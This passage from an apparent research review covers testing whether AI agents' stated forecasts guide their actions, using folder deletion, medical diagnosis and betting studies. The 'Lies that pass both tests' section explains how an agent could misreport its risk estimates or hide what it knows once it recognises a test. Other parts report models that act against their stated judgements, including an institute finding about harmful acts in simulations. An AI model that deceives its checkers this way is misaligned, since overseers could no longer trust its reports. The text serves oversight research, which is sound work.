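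Two rules limit the protection that BlackSwan offers. After three rewrites at the same step, the last version runs even if the agent has confirmed a suspicion about it. And deferred suspicions never block an action. This second rule is reasonable for doubts that the agent can resolve only by acting, such as whether the network will fail during a request. It is much less reasonable for deleting the folder. If the agent suspects that a job on another machine reads the files, but can't see that machine, it defers the suspicion and deletes the folder. For irreversible actions, a deferred suspicion should go to a person, along with the agent's forecasts of what will happen if the suspicion is true and if it is false.

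### What task success says about predictions

Oh and colleagues measured whether agents completed tasks, but didn't score the predictions from the "expect" step. In the alarm task, the agent had found two cancellations and predicted that its command would disable two alarms. That prediction was accurate, but the task would have failed because the agent wrongly assumed there were only two cancellations. An agent can also complete a task despite being wrong about a side effect that the tests ignore.

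BlackSwan's higher success rate is therefore good evidence that it catches mistakes in actions, but very weak evidence that the agent predicts consequences accurately. It blocked 54% of the actions it checked, yet the completion rate rose, so the gain can't come just from stopping the agent, as it could with the deliberately reversed guardrail predictions. The agent also blocked its own attempt to finish in 20.7% of the tasks it failed, compared with 2.9% of those it completed, which suggests that it tends to block actions when there is a real problem.

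Other experiments show that accuracy can rise while task success falls or barely changes. When Song and Cai removed the agent's uncertainty from their scoring, the share of correct beliefs rose from 43% to 49%, but task success fell from 20.5% to 8.2%. Each check took a step that the agent could have used for the task. Xu and colleagues gave their model extra training, which raised its average AUROC from 0.49 to 0.61 but left the robot's task success almost unchanged, at about 97%.

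AppWorld's databases show what each action changed, so a checker could score each of BlackSwan's predictions by comparing it with those changes. To score predictions about the versions that the agent blocked, the checker would have to run those versions in a copy of the apps.

### When a model assumes ordinary conditions

Consequence models can make the same kind of unstated assumption as agents. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the engineer's. A clean-up script reads its working folder from a variable, and the consequence model assumes the variable holds a path, as it would on the service where such scripts often run. On the real machine the variable doesn't exist, and the script deletes system programs.

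Imgrund and colleagues wrote 700 short scripts in seven difficult categories to measure how often models fail in unusual conditions. They had two public consequence models, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model, predict each script's output and its exit code, which shows whether the script finished normally. The table shows how often the predicted exit code was right.

| What happened | Scripts | Qwen-AgentWorld | Code World Model |
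|---|---|---|---|
| Finished normally | 612 | 97% | 88% |
| Ended with an error | 13 | 31% | 8% |
| Ran out of time or memory | 75 | 49% | 1% |
| All scripts | 700 | 91% | 77% |

The 91% accuracy is only four percentage points higher than always predicting a normal finish would have scored. The result for errors rests on only 13 scripts, so Qwen-AgentWorld's true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 60%. The 75 scripts that ran out of time or memory are stronger evidence that both models predict a normal finish too often.

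Imgrund and colleagues also report that up to 95% of predictions were wrong. That figure is for predicting the exact output in the worst category, where the result depended on facts outside the script that a model could only guess. It doesn't measure the share of harmful commands that an agent would run.

This optimism doesn't appear in every test. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,632 predictions. The models were right more often when the action failed or the environment blocked it (53%) than when it succeeded (16%). However, most of the failed or blocked actions were short, easy cases, and the gap shrank to 5 percentage points among more comparable cases.

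The models had more trouble with indirect effects, such as a job that breaks because someone deleted a folder. On average, they were right 43% of the time when an action changed nothing, but only 5% of the time when it changed something not named in the action. GPT-6 Astra, the best model, was right 50% of the time overall. The 5% figure somewhat overstates how much indirectness hurt accuracy, because nearly all of those cases also had long artificial histories, and refusals by several Claude models counted as failures.

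A *worst-case test* reports accuracy separately for the conditions in which a model is most likely to fail. For each important assumption, a checker writes some cases where it holds and others where it doesn't, then reports the worst result alongside the average. The worst result matters because an attacker who can choose the conditions will avoid the cases that the model predicts well.

Imgrund and colleagues recommend several precautions, which they haven't tested:

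- Give the consequence model facts about the real machine, such as its software versions, and let it look up more.
- Train it on misleading cases.
- Fix values such as the date before the prediction, and use the same values in the real run.
- Predict the same command several times and compare the results.
- Limit the time, memory and text that the model and the command can use.
- Treat both the agent and the consequence model as untrusted.

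The first directly addresses the missing variable. Repeating the prediction would help only if the model sometimes considered that the variable might not exist.

### Assumptions that nobody lists

None of these methods can test an assumption that nobody thinks of. In BlackSwan, the same model proposes the action, lists the suspicions and judges the evidence, so a blind spot can affect all three steps. The most common remaining error, at about 16 per 100 tasks, was a required change that the agent never made. Such an error involves no proposed action to question, although BlackSwan does check for what is still missing when the agent tries to finish. Song and Cai added a second judge built on the same model, and the share of correct beliefs in their two spatial environments rose only from 33.9% to 34.1%.

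A checker can estimate how much an agent overlooks by planting problems that make its assumptions false in sandboxed copies of the system. One copy might have an empty variable, another a link leading out of the folder, and another a job on a different machine. If the agent lists 12 of 20 planted problems before acting, it finds about 60% of problems like these. The checker can plant only problems that someone has already thought of, so old incident reports are a useful source.

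Comparing two lists of assumptions can give a rough estimate of how many both have missed. Suppose the agent lists eight important assumptions and a different model lists six, with four in common. If the lists are independent, the estimated total is 8 × 6/4 = 12. Together they contain ten, so about two are missing. If the models tend to miss the same assumptions, their lists will overlap more than independent ones would, and the estimate will be too low.

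Some observations can expose a false assumption that nobody has thought to test. The engineer could spend 35 days logging every program that reads the folder, which would reveal the packaging job. If the disk space is needed sooner, the engineer could move the folder to another disk instead of deleting it, and put it back if a job fails.

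## Testing whether the agent acts on its stated prediction

Checking the assumptions behind a prediction protects the folder only if the agent's choice depends on that prediction. An agent might give a 30% chance that some job still uses a folder, then decide whether to delete it for other reasons. Zhao and colleagues found that agents made poor use of the predictions they requested from a second model, and an agent can also disregard its own. A checker can't tell from one deletion whether the agent acted on its prediction. But an agent that acts on its probabilities will show a pattern in its choices over many deletions, and the checker can test for that pattern without access to the agent's internals.

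### Choices that reveal more than the forecast

Suppose an engineer has an agent review several hundred old folders. For each folder, one copy of the agent states the probability that any job will read it in the next 35 days, and another copy chooses whether to delete it. To learn the outcome for every folder, including those the agent chose to delete, the engineer records the choices without deleting anything and logs which folders the jobs read.

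The agent gives 200 of the folders a 30% chance of being in use, and chooses to delete half of them:

| Agent's choice | Folders | In use | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| Leave | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| All | 200 | 60 | 30% |

The 30% forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it leaves out information reflected in the agent's choices. The agent gives every folder the same forecast, yet its choices separate safer folders from riskier ones. An engineer who uses only the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.21. An engineer who also looks at the choices can forecast 15% for the folders the agent would delete and 45% for the rest, which lowers the score to 0.1875, an improvement of about 11%.

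Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, propose two tests of whether a stated probability could be the belief behind an agent's choices. The first is for *sufficiency*, the property that a stated probability contains everything the agent's choices reveal about the outcome. In symbols, every action a must satisfy

P(θ = 1 | p, a) = P(θ = 1 | p)

Here p is the stated probability, and θ is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, the right side is 30%, but the left side is 15% when the agent deletes the folder and 45% when it doesn't.

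An agent that acts on its stated probability must pass this test, even if it sometimes chooses at random, because its choice depends only on that probability and on chance. Among the folders it rates at 30%, it is equally likely to remove those in use and those that aren't, so its choice gives no further information about whether a folder is in use.

The checker doesn't need to know the agent's goals. An agent that cares a lot about avoiding broken jobs might delete only folders it rates below 2%, while one that mostly wants free space might delete everything below 40%. Goals affect the cutoff each agent uses, but they don't help it tell which of the folders it rates at 30% are unused.

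An honest agent can fail this test if the engineer sets it up badly. If the engineer carries out the deletions and scores the event "a job fails", the deletions will cause some of the failures, so the agent's choices will predict the outcome whatever it believed. Grouping forecasts into wide bands causes a different error. Suppose the engineer pools forecasts of 20% and 40%, and the agent deletes the folders at 20% and leaves those at 40%. Its choices then give more information than the band's average of 30%, but no more than its own forecasts.

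The test also assumes that the agent's goals concern only the action and the event. Suppose an agent honestly gives every folder a 10% chance of being in use, but prefers to delete large folders because they free more space. If jobs use large folders more often, its choices will help predict which folders are in use, even though it doesn't know about the connection. Yamin and colleagues count any such link as part of the agent's belief, because no one can tell from choices alone whether it comes from the agent's beliefs or its preferences. The engineer can avoid this confusion by comparing folders of similar size.

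### Choices that follow the probability

An agent that stated random numbers and chose at random would pass the sufficiency test, because its choices would give no information about any folder. Yamin and colleagues therefore also test for *action-guidance*, meaning that the agent's choices shift systematically as its stated probability rises.

Suppose an agent deletes 90% of the folders it gives a 5% chance of being used by a job, 40% of those it gives 20%, and 90% of those it gives 50%. As the chance of use rises, an agent that wants to keep jobs running should delete less often, and one that wants to break them should delete more often. Neither goal explains a deletion rate that falls and then rises, so the stated probability can't be guiding these choices.

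With three possible actions, the share of one action can rise and fall for good reasons. In this example, the agent can also ask a person:

| Stated chance of use | Delete | Ask a person | Leave | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.125 |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.75 |

The last column uses a number for each action, d(a) = u(a, 1) − u(a, 0), where u(a, θ) is the value of action a to the agent when the outcome is θ. So d is how much more the agent values an action if the folder is in use than if it isn't. The table sets it at 0 for deleting, 0.5 for asking and 1 for leaving. If q(a | p) is the share of cases with stated probability p in which the agent takes action a, action-guidance requires

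Σ q(a | p) d(a) ≤ Σ q(a | p′) d(a) whenever p < p′

The average must also strictly rise whenever the shares change. The inequality holds because an action's expected value is (1 − p)u(a, 0) + p·u(a, 1), so raising the probability from p to p′ adds (p′ − p)d(a). Actions with a higher d(a) gain more, so an agent that acts on the probability should choose them more often.

The checker doesn't know d, so a computer searches for a set of values, not all equal, that satisfies the inequality. The agent fails only if no such set exists. A failure therefore rules out every goal that depends on the action and the event.

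Yamin and colleagues prove that, apart from the requirement of a strict rise, an agent's record passes both tests exactly when some near-rational agent that truly held the stated probabilities could have produced it. "Near-rational" covers agents that make random errors and agents that balance their goals against staying close to a default behaviour. A checker who knows the probabilities, choices and outcomes but not the agent's goals therefore can't make the tests much stricter.

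### Four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues tried this on four diagnostic tasks. Two used real records of structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two used probability models that an expert had built for children brought in with fever or crying. For each task, they drew 200 cases and gave each one to an AI model five times. The AI model stated the probability of the condition in one conversation and, in another, chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Diagnosis suits these tests because the AI model's choice can't affect whether the patient is already ill.

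The study tested three models in four configurations: DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning. Newer models have overtaken all three. A statistical test rejected sufficiency in all 16 combinations of configuration and task. To measure how far sufficiency failed, the researchers trained one predictor of the patient's condition on the stated probability alone and another on the probability and the action. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared error on held-out cases, the same measure as the 11% for the folders.

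| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10% | 7% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22% | −3% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 11% | 5% | 30% | 15% |

The improvement was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 combinations. The negative figure means that knowing the action made the predictions slightly worse. The test's rejections are a poor guide to how much a forecast leaves out. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the test statistic was about 0.145 for both heart disease and fever, but knowing the action improved predictions by 18% in one and not at all in the other.

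Rounding can't explain the larger gaps. If an agent rounds to the nearest ten points, a forecast of 30% covers estimates from 25% to 35%. A choice between two actions could at best split those estimates into groups averaging 27.5% and 32.5%, which would improve the predictions by about 0.3%. Recalibrating the probabilities didn't restore sufficiency, because recalibration can't separate cases that share a forecast.

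The results for action-guidance were better. Choices were strictly ordered by stated probability in nine of the 16 combinations, although in two of those the lower end of the confidence interval was barely above zero. Six more were consistent with a weaker ordering, in which choices sometimes change without moving in the right direction. Llama 4 Scout on fever was the only clear violation. On crying, the same model had the most strongly ordered choices, yet its actions improved predictions by 11%, so an agent's actions can follow its stated probability closely and still carry information that the probability leaves out.

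Yamin and colleagues also checked the forecasts for coherence. The models whose choices best fitted their stated probabilities didn't reliably do well on this check.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

An agent that acts on a belief should act on the same belief when the decision changes. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this by asking models 16 questions about each case. (Bryan Wilder also worked on the medical study, so the two papers share an approach.) They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

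- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease
- whether a player in the game Werewolf secretly holds the role of the werewolf
- which of two versions of a social science experiment will produce the higher average result

One question asked for a numerical probability, and two asked for a rating on a five-point scale. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to vote a player out.

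The researchers then assumed that a single hidden number z, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. The stated probability should scatter around z. Each decision should follow

logit P(yes | z) = β × (logit z − logit t)

where t is the belief at which the model says yes half the time, and β is how sharply its choices change around that point. Suppose t is 10%. With a β of 4, the model says yes in 5% of cases when its belief is 5%, and in 96% when its belief is 20%. With a β of 1, those figures are 32% and 69%, so its belief is a much weaker guide to what it will do.

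After fitting these curves on some cases, Smolin and Wilder inferred z for new cases from some of a model's answers and predicted the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of the variation. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two hidden numbers instead of one, or more flexible curves, did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the predictions were also accurate for a type of decision or a domain that the researchers had left out of the fitting.

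In the best models, a checker can measure this belief from the stated probability alone, which had over 90% of the predictive power of all 16 answers, counting only performance above chance. For example, if all 16 answers together ranked 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability alone ranked 87%, they would be 40 and 37 points above the 50% expected by chance, and 37 is about 93% of 40. In weak models, the stated probability was a considerably poorer summary of the belief.

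### The same threshold in three forms

Twelve of the yes-or-no decisions came with an explicit rule, and Smolin and Wilder wrote each rule in three equivalent ways. For the folder, where "yes" means checking by hand before deleting, a 10% threshold could take these forms:

- **Threshold:** check if the chance that a job uses the folder is above 10%.
- **Costs:** failing to check a folder in use costs nine times as much as checking one needlessly.
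- **Bet:** checking gains nine points if the folder is in use and loses one point if it isn't.

An agent that maximises its expected score should switch at 10% each time. For the bet, the expected score is 9p − (1 − p), which is positive exactly when p is above 0.1. The researchers used thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33%, and estimated each model's actual switching point from its answers.

Of the three models Smolin and Wilder show in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds and switched at nearly the same belief in all three forms. Qwen3 32B was less accurate, and the small model Gemma 3 4B was worse still. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before accepting a bet. Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could justify this, so it isn't necessarily a mistake. But it means an engineer who knows a weak model's stated probability and instructions still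 can't be sure what it will do.

### Different reasoning, different belief

Two runs of one model can form different beliefs about the same case. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason five separate times about each of 30 cases per domain, and asked for a probability five times after each stretch of reasoning. Differences between the stretches of reasoning accounted for roughly half of the variation in the answers to a case. A probability from one run still helped predict decisions in another, but predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when the probability and the decision followed the same reasoning.

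Suppose one copy of an agent happens to look at the schedule and bases its stated probability on that, while another looks at when programs last opened the folder and bases its choice on that. Each copy is honest and acts on what it believes, but the agent fails the sufficiency test because the second copy's choice reflects information that the first copy's forecast lacked. Yamin and colleagues took probabilities and choices from separate conversations, so some of the gap they measured could have come from such differences between runs, even if no single run would have acted on information missing from its own forecast.

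An engineer can reduce the problem by giving two copies of the agent the same reasoning about the folder, then asking one for the probability and the other for the choice. If the choices still distinguish the folders in use from the rest, differences in the copies' earlier reasoning can't explain it.

### Bets against stated beliefs

Other experiments have found much larger gaps between what models say and what they do. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models for the probabilities of events on the forecasting site Metaculus. It then gave each model $100, showed it the market's probability, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model that gives an event a 70% probability should bet on it if the market's probability is 40%, and against it if the market's is 80%.

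No model took the side favoured by its own stated probability more than 79% of the time in any setting, and the GPT models took the other side more often than not. When the goal was to maximise the logarithm of their money, a standard way to penalise large risks, most models' bets were further from the best bet than a bet of zero. Yet the side they took under this goal correlated at about 90% with the side they took when the goal was to maximise the money itself, so something consistent other than the stated probability was guiding the bets.

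The market's probability is evidence, so a model might reasonably revise its estimate after seeing it. That would explain smaller bets, but not bets on the other side. If a model moves from 70% part of the way toward the market's 40%, its estimate is still higher than the market's.

A simpler mistake, betting on whatever seems likely even when the price is too high, could account for some of the results. A model making this mistake would bet on an event it thought was 70% likely when the market put it at 80%, and would lose money on average. Pal and colleagues first checked that the models understood betting by offering them odds on a fair coin, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly. But that check couldn't expose this mistake, because both sides of a fair coin are equally likely.

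The gap was smaller when betting wasn't involved. In another experiment, models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool that always gave the right answer. They generally searched more when their confidence was low, but the correlation was only moderate, and it was close to zero for some combinations of model and confidence measure. In a third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models tended to keep the answers they were more confident in, though not consistently. Across the experiments, good calibration correlated only weakly with consistent behaviour, averaging 0.17 over just seven models.

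*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar failure in models that can decline to answer. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses four, and declining scores zero, a model should answer only when it is more than 80% confident. The models' stated confidence was useful, but they mostly failed to apply it well when deciding whether to decline, and kept answering when the penalties were high.

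### Evidence that changes the choice but not the forecast

A model's choices can also change while its stated probability barely moves. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked twelve models whether particular stocks would close higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. Each model could give a probability, search the web, or decline because nobody can know. Aggarwal counted giving a probability as a commitment.

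Models committed 6.5% of the time when given only the question and 54.0% of the time when given a full panel of market indicators. The average distance of their stated probabilities from 50% grew only from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points.

The panels behind that rise contained genuine data. In a separate experiment, Aggarwal replaced every figure on the panel with a plausible one from another date. Models committed 24.5% of the time with a short genuine panel, 37.6% with a full genuine panel and 36.8% with a full fabricated one. Invented figures therefore had about the same effect as real ones, though the increase was about 12 points, compared with 48 in the earlier result. It came mainly from three Claude models. Four of the twelve models never committed, and three nearly always did.

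These results are weaker evidence that models act against their beliefs than the 48 points make them seem. A model that answers "52%" has committed by this definition, but its answer doesn't contradict the belief that the question is a coin flip. If only answers at least 15 points from 50% count, the commitment rate with the full panel drops from 54.0% to 7.5%. The panels clearly affected whether models answered, but rarely led models to answer confidently.

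*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a model often called an act harmful when asked about it separately, but was no less likely to do it in simulations. Five of the six other models compared showed a similar gap, although that number depended partly on how the separate question was worded.

### Why the results differ

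Capability explains only part of the disagreement. Pal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and small open models. Smolin and Wilder got their best results from newer models, and the weaker models they tested did much worse. But some of the models in the Institute's tests were among the strongest available, and Aggarwal found no clear relationship between a model's strength and its tendency to commit. On three further sets of unpredictable questions, Claude Opus 4.8 committed 86% of the time with a panel, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never did.

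The studies also measured different things. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to delete only folders with less than a 10% chance of being in use, but the agent deletes every folder it rates below 30%. A 30% threshold on its stated probabilities predicts all its choices, so it would do very well in Smolin and Wilder's main analysis, which estimates a separate threshold for each decision. But it would break its instructions on every folder between 10% and 30%. Tests with a fixed correct threshold, such as one set by a market price or a penalty for wrong answers, would count each of those deletions as a failure.

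The sufficiency and action-guidance tests would also miss much of what Aggarwal found. Suppose an agent gives each folder in a group a 5% chance of being in use. It deletes 30% of them when it sees a plain list, and 80% when the list comes with a professional-looking but useless report. If 5% of both the deleted and the kept folders are in use, with or without the report, the choices give no further information about use, so sufficiency holds. The agent can also pass the action-guidance test, because its deletions can still fall steadily as its stated probability rises. To tell the report's influence from harmless randomness, the engineer has to keep the folders the same, add or remove the report, and see whether the choices change when the stated probability doesn't.

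Smolin and Wilder's study also differs from a long agent task in how directly it prompts the model to consider the probability. Each decision in the study was a single question, and most came with a rule for turning a probability into a choice. An agent partway through a long clean-up job gets no such reminder and is focused on finishing. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, and Smolin and Wilder list tasks beyond single decisions as future work. Their results are therefore good evidence that strong models can act on a consistent belief, but much weaker evidence that agents do so throughout a long task.

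Asking an agent for its judgement before it acts seems to help. When Aggarwal told models to classify each question as predictable or not before acting, commitments with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An equally long instruction to be thorough lowered them only to 47.6%. Models committed just 0.4% of the time after calling a question unpredictable. Pal and colleagues also found that open models responded to challenges more consistently when they had to state their confidence along with their answer. An engineer could require the agent to write down the chance that a folder is in use before it can propose deleting it.

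The engineer needs a fairly large test to find out whether the agent's choices match its forecasts. With 100 folders in each group, chance would almost never produce a gap as wide as 15% against 45%. To detect a gap of 25% against 35% four times in five, the engineer would need about 330 folders in each group, all with the same stated probability. Knowing the agent's choices would improve the forecasts by only about 1% in that case, so a small failure of sufficiency may not be worth looking for.

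### Lies that pass both tests

Yamin and colleagues concede that their tests can't rule out that an agent is deliberately misreporting its probabilities. Passing shows only that an agent that really believed the stated probabilities could have behaved the same way in the cases tested.

One kind of lie is easy to construct. Suppose an agent halves every risk it reports:

| Agent's own estimate | Stated probability | Share it deletes |
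|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 90% |
| 20% | 10% | 60% |
| 40% | 20% | 10% |

The stated numbers are false, but each one corresponds to exactly one estimate, so they contain all the information the agent uses, and sufficiency holds. The agent also deletes less often as the stated probability rises, so it passes the action-guidance test. Scoring the forecasts against outcomes would show that jobs use twice as many folders as the agent predicted, but not whether the agent had lied or was honestly too optimistic.

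Hiding what distinguishes one folder from another is harder. If an agent believes that some folders have a 15% chance of being in use and others 45%, but reports 30% for all of them, its choices will reveal the difference as soon as it uses what it knows. To hide the difference, it has to make worse choices, deleting some of the folders it thinks are more likely to be in use, as though it couldn't tell them apart from the others. An agent that recognised the test could do this for a few hundred folders and go back to using its knowledge afterwards.

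Both tests could also miss an agent that lies very rarely. They combine many cases, so a false report about one folder in a thousand would barely change either result, even if that folder were the only one that mattered.

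## Looking for predictions the agent does not state

An agent that halves every risk it reports can pass the tests of sufficiency and action-guidance, and a checker can't apply those tests to an agent that never states a probability. The checker can still look for the agent's predictions in the choices it makes when its goals change, and in its network's activations.

### Recovering a model from choices

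*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works. The proof also gives a procedure for recovering that knowledge from the agent's choices.

Suppose a build on a test server fails 30% of the time, and the agent knows this but has never said so. The checker gives it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

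- Print "A", then run the build 100 times and get at most k failures.
- Print "B", then run the build 100 times and get more than k failures.

The agent's first action shows which result it thinks is more likely. When k is 29, more than k failures is more likely (54% against 46%), so the agent prints "B". When k is 30, at most k failures is more likely (55% against 45%), so it prints "A". The checker raises k from zero until the agent switches to "A" at 30, then divides by 100 to get 30%. The checker needs only the first action for each goal, so nobody has to run the builds.

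The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, and that the agent can see the whole state and get from any state to any other. The agent must always make the same choice in the same situation. It must also be competent, meaning that for every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best anyone could achieve. If p is the true probability and p̂ is the checker's estimate, then

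|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

A goal with 100 builds has 201 steps, one for the first action and two for each build (starting it and getting the required result). If p is 50% and the agent is perfect (δ = 0), the error is at most √(0.5/200), or 5 percentage points. If the agent is only guaranteed to succeed half as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most about 7 points.

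The bound is much less useful for rare harms. If a build has a 1% chance of corrupting its output, the error for the same perfect agent could be about 1 percentage point, so the estimate could be zero. Reducing the possible error to a tenth of a percentage point would take an agent that is competent at goals with almost 20,000 steps. The bound doesn't cover permanent damage, because it assumes that every state is reachable, and an agent that has deleted the only copy of a folder can't return to the state it started from.

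The theorem does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind can reveal nothing about its environment's probabilities. Suppose its goal is to have enough free space immediately after its next action. It needs to know that deleting files is more likely to work than compressing them, but it will delete files whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%.

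Real agents don't meet the theorem's standard of competence, so Richens and colleagues tested the procedure on agents that clearly fell short of it, trained in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal length, the agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about how accurate the recovered probabilities would be. The probabilities were still fairly accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

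As stated, the theorem recovers facts about the environment that a competent agent must have learned. A checker usually wants to know what the agent itself expects, including where it is mistaken. Richens and colleagues point out that the same procedure recovers the agent's expectations if its choices are nearly optimal according to its own model. This could expose the agent that states half the risk it believes. If it states a 20% chance of failure but believes the chance is 40%, it will switch from "B" to "A" at about 40 failures. To hide its belief, it would have to choose the option that it thinks is less likely to succeed.

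*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that choose at random and to environments that the agent can only partly observe. For agents that choose at random, the guarantee requires δ to be below one half and is somewhat weaker. For a perfect agent, 100 builds and a p of 50%, the largest possible error rises from 5 percentage points to about 7.

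### What behaviour leaves open

A checker who recovers all these probabilities may still be unable to predict what the agent will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an agent that always chooses the best decision according to its causal model. The paper assumes that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where people have observed the agent. It examines what observers can conclude about the decisions the agent will make after the environment changes.

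In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, here called X and Y, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Doctors consider using the system for patients who take another drug that always brings blood pressure to a healthy level. The table gives each treatment's chance of a good outcome, calculated from their two causal models.

| Situation | Treatment X | Treatment Y |
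|---|---|---|
| Patients seen so far, according to both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the other drug, according to the first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the other drug, according to the second model | 80% | 40% |

Both models also give the same figure for how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome has occurred. They differ only on the 60% of patients whose blood pressure is normally poor. For treatment X, the first model predicts that none of these patients would do well if the drug corrected their blood pressure, while the second predicts that all of them would. Nobody has observed that situation, so the system's past behaviour fits both models equally well, and observers can't tell which treatment the system will choose.

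Sometimes observers can rule out a decision. In a case like this one, they can rule out X if

P(healthy pressure and good outcome | Y) + P(healthy pressure and bad outcome | X) > 1

Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the observers can't rule out X. If 90% of patients already had healthy blood pressure, the sum might be 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, and the observers would know that the system will not choose X. So the system's past behaviour is a good guide to what it will do in a new situation only when the observers have already seen many cases like it. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system knows that something has changed but not how, observers can't rule out any decision, however much of its behaviour they have seen.

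It is also hard to tell from an agent's behaviour what it expects to happen to particular people. Suppose treatment Y works for 60% of the observed patients and treatment X works for 40%. An agent that chooses Y might believe that this choice harms nobody. It might equally believe that Y helps 60% of patients and harms the other 40%, each of whom would have done well on X.

These results are compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues because the paired goals reveal only what an agent expects in an environment whose rules stay fixed. In the medical example, the goals could at best recover the probabilities that both models share. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to a new environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one, because different causes can produce the same transition probabilities. An engineer might therefore learn from an agent's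 choices that it expects 8% of deletions on the build server to break a job, but not what it would expect after someone moved the jobs to another machine. To narrow the possibilities, the engineer can watch the agent in several environments or examine its internals.

### Finding a prediction and showing that the agent uses it

Suppose the engineer wants to know whether the agent's network contains a prediction that deleting a folder will break a job. A probe could look for one as follows:

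1. Make pairs of sandboxed servers that differ only in whether some job reads the folder, and make sure that the agent has evidence of the job in the files it reads.
2. Record the network's activations just before the agent chooses.
3. Train a probe on some of the pairs to tell from the activations whether a deletion would break a job, and test it on the others.
4. Train another probe on the raw text that the agent read, and a third on the activations of a network with random weights.
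5. Copy activations from one server's run into the run for its partner, and see whether the agent's choice changes.

The fourth step matters because a probe can compute the answer itself. If the names of folders in use tend to contain the word "release", a probe could learn that rule from any activations that preserve the name, even if the agent never connected the name with a job. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) guarded against this by comparing their probes with ones that received only the raw observation. They also kept the probes small, with 160 parameters in the simplest kind, which limits how much a probe can compute on its own.

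A probe that passes this comparison shows only that the information is present, so the fifth step tests whether the agent uses it. Suppose the agent deletes the folder on 90% of servers without the job and 20% of servers with it. If copying one set of activations from servers without the job into servers with it raises the deletion rate from 20% to 75%, those activations account for 55 points of the 70-point difference. The engineer should also copy activations between servers that both have the job, which should change the deletion rate very little. If the rate changes a lot, the copying itself is disrupting the agent.

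### The belief-action gap

Okcu and colleagues tried to measure how far an agent's actions depart from the information inside it. They recorded 3,194 decisions in 200 attempts at their small grid with a key and a locked door. Probes estimated where the network represented the agent as being, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. A second model, fitted to the agent's own moves, estimated how much the agent valued each state. The *belief-action gap* is

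R = max E[value after the best move] − E[value after the chosen move]

where E averages over the states that the probes consider possible, and the best move is the one with the highest such average. Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the agent is in a cell where moving up is worth 1, and a 20% chance that it is in one where moving up is worth nothing. Moving left is worth 0.5 from either. Moving up then has an expected value of 0.8, so an agent that moves left has a gap of 0.3.

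The average gap fell from 0.467 before the agent reasoned to 0.268 afterwards. This is fairly weak evidence that reasoning brought the agent's actions closer to its beliefs. The value model correctly predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, while guessing among the four directions would get 25%. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the value model separately for the two stages, so the two gaps aren't measured in quite the same way.

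The probes also became less precise, identifying the agent's exact position 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterwards. A less certain belief can shrink the gap by itself. Suppose moving up is worth 1 in one cell and 0 in another, and moving left is the reverse. If the probes assign a 90% probability to the first cell and 10% to the second, moving left produces a gap of 0.8. If the probabilities are 55% and 45%, the gap is only 0.1.

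The evidence about when the agent decides is clearer. Its preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the reasoning, while its answers to questions about the grid hardly changed. Okcu and colleagues compared six such answers before and after 682 changes of preference, and found that any of the answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 cases. All six answers stayed correct in 66 of the 161 cases where the agent abandoned a best move for a worse one. At least in this small environment, something other than a change in those beliefs seems to have caused most changes of preference.

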